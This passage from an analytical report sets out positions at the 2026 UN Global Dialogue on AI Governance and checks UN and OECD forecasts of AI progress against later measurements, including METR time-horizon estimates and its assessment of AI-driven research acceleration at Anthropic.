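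This was probably not a simple split between rich and poor countries, with only the rich ones concerned about safety. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other type of participant. However, these totals do not show how African or Asian organisations ranked the topics.

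António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, addressed both acceleration and development. He said that AI was advancing "at runaway speed", a phrase that ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, also quoted, and he called for common safety baselines for frontier systems. He also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and computing power. He said that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and that public investment in developing countries' AI capacity was "a rounding error" by comparison.

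Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". In the United Nations transcript, the bloc treated the Panel's report as confirmation of what developing countries had been saying. It asked for permanent capacity-building programmes, voluntary funding, a Dialogue that leads to action and better coordination within the UN. The request for better coordination was justified, since the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a transcript of the second day, records 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies, only 87 of which involved more than one body.

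Developing countries also raised safety. Eswatini's prime minister wanted rules that governments could enforce, and said AI systems should not be allowed to determine "their own growth path outside clear human authority". Zambia, speaking for a group that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building, asked countries to share safety test data as well as build data centres. Lesotho wanted open models, but also human oversight and a way for people to challenge decisions.

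The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), an attendee's notes, reports that she promoted wide adoption of AI, with industry as a full partner, and argued that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. The notes record little from her on the AI divide or acceleration. A State Department official had opposed global standards but seen value in coordinating on "real-world harms", as the headline of Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) puts it.

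China concentrated on development and its own diplomatic position. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, asked countries to focus on capacity-building and to use the UN as the main channel. He defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This principle appeals to countries that fear dependence and also helps Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

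The European Union put more weight on speed. Its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes frontier AI as reaching capabilities "unimaginable only a few months or even weeks ago" and warns of a race to the bottom. It also cautions that governments were making decisions based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure because the political debate had moved ahead of the evidence. The EU therefore wanted the Panel to provide a factual baseline and to work free of outside pressure.

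The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, named four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for sustainable development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them will take sustained investment.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system.
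- Governing AI requires international cooperation, for which the UN offers a place to meet.

None of these points mentions how fast AI is advancing, although speakers had raised the subject. Germany's digital minister said AI might develop "faster than any of us realize", and Richardson records several leaders warning that top companies were moving towards AI that improves itself. The subject was probably left out because a list of agreements favours points that nearly everyone accepts. Few delegations would object to better skills or child protection, but a sentence about acceleration might have implied support for limits on frontier AI.

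### Too alarmed or too vague?

The American government has been the most prominent critic of what it sees as excessive alarm. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House's science and technology director recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to turn the discussion "from safety to opportunity" a year earlier. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI and warned against bureaucracy and central control.

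One reply is that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has such control, and the Panel's report includes a good deal about the benefits of AI. The EU also argued that safety rules can help AI spread, because people will not adopt AI they do not trust. But Washington has some reason to worry about where these talks might lead. In Geneva, Luxembourg's prime minister said governments should be prepared to adopt binding rules where voluntary principles fell short, and the former Irish president Mary Robinson called for steps towards an AI governance agency.

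Other critics thought the UN process was too vague to matter. Before the Dialogue, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. Such statements still filled much of the official programme, and most countries had three minutes before the microphone switched off. Some participants in the Brookings discussion found the talks abstract and saw no clear path forward. The South Centre is an organisation of developing countries, and its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for implementation, money and measurable progress.

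Chatham House gives the best reply to these critics, which is that the Dialogue cannot constrain the United States or China but can help other countries make their rules compatible. Costa Rica suggested a minimum version by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, common incident reports and tests in many languages. This is modest and achievable, and it would help with both concerns, because shared incident reporting would give a small country early warning of problems other countries had already found.

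Common definitions would not help much if capabilities jumped suddenly, since they do not give anyone the authority to respond. The process may also be short of time. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the UN then had no mandate to hold a third.

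## How the assessments compare with later measurements

Much of what the UN and OECD bodies wrote about the speed of AI progress cannot be tested against later measurements, because no result would contradict it. Usually it gives no date or unit.

| Source | Statement | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, December 2023 | Technical advances "continue accelerating" | A steady rate in 2023 |
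| Advisory Body's poll, May 2024 | 74% of experts expected technical change to speed up within 18 months | A steady or slower rate up to November 2025 |
| OECD expert group, 2024 | Ten benefits and ten risks | Nothing, because the lists have no dates |
| OECD scenarios, February 2026 | A projected task length for each scenario | Measured lengths far from the projection |
| Scientific Panel, July 2026 | The length of certain software tasks doubles every four to seven months | A doubling time outside that range |
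| Scientific Panel, July 2026 | Agents will "soon" complete tasks that take days or weeks | Nothing, because "soon" has no limit |
| Scientific Panel, July 2026 | "Some forecasters" expect AI-written code to speed up progress | Nothing, as long as some forecasters do |

A figure can also be correct when published and out of date a few months later.

### What happened after the 2024 poll

The experts in the Risk Global Pulse Check compared the 18 months from May 2024 with the three months before. On METR's trend, the length of software tasks that AI could finish doubled about 3.6 times in those 18 months. At the earlier pace it would have doubled about 2.7 times, so progress was roughly a third faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), found a similar pattern by calendar year, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically,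 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less conclusive because it began rising faster around April 2024, in the middle of the three months that respondents used for comparison. Epoch AI's interval for the date of that change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. If the change came early in that interval, progress was already fast when the poll opened, and "remain the same" was the right answer. If it came in August 2024, progress in the next 18 months was about 75% faster than in the previous three. The data are too sparse to measure progress reliably over only three months.

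The majority was therefore probably right that progress would accelerate, at least in programming and mathematics. The few who expected a slowdown were wrong on both measures. The poll did not define "accelerate" or "substantially accelerate", so nobody can determine which was the better answer.

The Advisory Body's earlier claim was less accurate. Its members wrote in December 2023 that technical advances "continue accelerating", which was probably wrong as a description of 2023 but worked well as a forecast. METR's trend was steady until October 2024, and Epoch AI's best estimate is that its index began to accelerate in April 2024.

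Most respondents (89%) also expected adoption to speed up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. This supports the respondents' expectation only loosely, because revenue depends on prices and a few heavy users as well as on how many people use AI, and yearly figures cannot isolate the spring of 2024.

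### The OECD scenarios after ten months

The OECD's scenarios describe 2030, so events in 2026 can rule out a scenario but cannot confirm one. The OECD has not updated the ratings behind the scenarios, so the projected task lengths are the only numbers that can be tested. The table below projects task lengths from 137 minutes at the end of October 2025, using the doubling times that Hobbs and colleagues assumed.

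| Scenario | Projected task length in early December 2026 | When the projection reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours | Never |
| Progress Slows | 7.3 hours | July 2027 |
| Progress Continues | 8.4 hours | March 2027 |
| Progress Accelerates | 9 hours | February 2027 |

AI passed all four projections almost immediately. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at about 12 hours, a level the fastest scenario didn't reach until a year later. The estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the roughly three hours that all four scenarios projected for that month.

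The bottom of the interval is also above 4.6 hours, where task length stops growing in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, so that scenario was wrong as a projection for software. METR first published an estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, seventeen days after the OECD paper came out. The OECD's variation in which AI improves only at mathematics and coding is still consistent with the estimate, because it allows for gains in software.

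The starting point explains part of the error. The OECD began its projections in October 2025 with GPT-5, which was already nearly three months old. A model released that November had a horizon of almost five hours. The rest of the error could come from a real acceleration, noise in METR's estimates, or both.

By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It released a new version of the test in November, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new version includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did badly on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new tests for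 AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Those two tasks draw on creativity and critical thinking, where the results look more like the Progress Slows scenario. But they are weak evidence, because METR's staff set a demanding standard and a single round of results shows the level of ability but not how fast it is rising.

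AI also performs worse on everyday professional work than its test results suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data OpenAI and Google had published on AI's performance on their own research tasks. He compared the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside each company with the length implied by the models' benchmark scores. The benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at the pace METR measured after October 2024.

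Some of that gap may come from the benchmark estimates, which Naam derived by converting index scores into time horizons longer than METR could reliably measure. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on benchmarks. METR had found in 2025 that horizons in several other fields were shorter than in software but grew at similar rates. If Naam is right, horizons for messy research work have grown more slowly.

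Physical work probably fits one of the slower scenarios. In July the Scientific Panel still listed interaction with physical systems among AI's limitations. Self-driving, the only physical skill in METR's 2025 comparison, had been improving at a rate of about one doubling every 20 months. On the OECD's scale, robots are at level 2 in Progress Slows and level 3 in Progress Continues. Choosing between the two scenarios would require a new rating on that scale, which neither source provides.

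Assessing language, social interaction, vision and memory would also require new ratings, because coding and mathematics scores are weak evidence of those abilities. No single scenario fits every capability well, but Progress Continues comes closest. Software and mathematics are ahead of it, while judgement and physical work are behind. This is largely the order that the nine experts interviewed by the OECD had expected.

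### The Panel's figures by the autumn

The Scientific Panel reported a best score of 88% on FrontierMath, excluding the test's fourth and hardest tier, based on data up to April or May 2026 (the two titles of its chart give different months). Benjamin Todd wrote in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September.

The two scores are directly comparable only if Todd's also leaves out the fourth tier. If it does, the best model's failure rate halved in about four months, from 12% to 6%. If his score includes that tier, the improvement was larger. The Panel's figure was out of date in either case, and the test has little room left to measure further progress.

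The Panel's range of four to seven months for task length to double is harder to check. METR's estimates rose from almost five hours for a model released in November 2025 to roughly 17 hours by April 2026. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two and a half months, much faster than the Panel's range. But the calculation uses only two models, and METR considers the later estimate unreliable. The range may already have been too slow when the Panel published it, but these data are not enough to tell.

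The best test of the Panel's word "accelerating" is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company.

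The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

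The earlier period in this comparison began in March 2024, about when the Panel's chart shows progress on the index speeding up. METR therefore found a further acceleration beyond the one the Panel had reported. The Panel could hardly have seen it, because its chart's data ended in December 2025, only two months after the further acceleration began. The Panel claimed acceleration without qualification in its introduction, and by November that claim had much better support than in July, at least for one company.

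METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

There is also some doubt about whether the pace changed permanently. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are also consistent with a one-off jump from Anthropic's Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI had faced a similar difficulty with the reasoning models of 2024.

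### The research feedback loop

In July the Panel wrote that AI-written code "creates a feedback loop", but said only that some forecasters expected this to affect the pace of progress. Four months later, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026. On METR's central figures, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in Anthropic's rate of progress.

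METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Its staff were confident, however, that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

If AI really did double the pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Let $c$ be the contribution of computing power to the yearly rate of progress and $s$ the contribution of better methods. If $c$ stays the same and the total doubles, the new contribution of better methods, $s'$, must satisfy:

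$$\frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

If the two had contributed equally, researchers would have to improve their methods three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes labour and computing power matter about equally and that experiments get no extra computing power, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Her overall range is four to nine times. She raises her estimate to roughly ten times because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

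The public evidence implies a smaller effect. In a note published a week after the Panel's report, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good as the old, they would be about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight) under a standard economic model. With Cotra's assumptions, that would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.3, the low end of what METR considered believable.

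AI may also have sped up other parts of research, or helped much more by October than in the spring. The simple model could also be wrong. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, so the evidence that might settle this is mostly secret. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, but not what they contained.

The Panel was therefore too cautious by the evidence available in November, but not clearly wrong in July. METR began its work at Anthropic only on 12 August, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Even so, the effect that the Panel left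 to forecasters may already have been under way at one of the companies it was describing.

The Panel's outlook gives no dates, but it could still prove wrong about the order of events. It expects governance frameworks to be in place before agents can organise and improve themselves. Companies that use AI to speed up their own research do not yet have such agents, since people still direct the work. METR's finding makes the Panel's order look less likely but doesn't refute it.

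### How old the data were

| Source | Latest data | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body's poll | 25 May 2024 | 19 September 2024 | Nearly 4 months |
| OECD expert group's survey | August to September 2023 | 14 November 2024 | About 14 months |
| OECD scenarios: research reviewed | October 2025 | 3 February 2026 | About 3 months |
| OECD scenarios: starting ratings | November 2024 | 3 February 2026 | About 15 months |
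| Scientific Panel: benchmark scores | April or May 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
| Scientific Panel: trend charts | December 2025 | 1 July 2026 | About 6 months |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 1 week |

The delay mattered most for the OECD's starting ratings, which predate most reasoning models, and for the Panel's trend charts. The OECD expert group's work had the least trouble with it, because a ranking without dates becomes outdated slowly.

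The Panel could have avoided part of its delay. Between 20 February and 8 May 2026, METR published time horizons for five models that were too new for the Panel's chart, the last of them almost eight weeks before the report. METR's latest estimate was about three and a half times the longest horizon in the chart. The Panel had adapted a finished chart from Epoch AI, but it could easily have added a sentence with the newer figure.

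Some delay is unavoidable because METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. It also skips some releases. On 8 May it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

Companies also use new models internally before they release them, so published measurements lag behind the companies' newest models. METR shortened the delay to a week by working inside Anthropic and studying data on unreleased models. The Panel has no right to such access, so it can cite METR's conclusion about Anthropic in its 2027 report but will not be able to check most of the evidence behind it.
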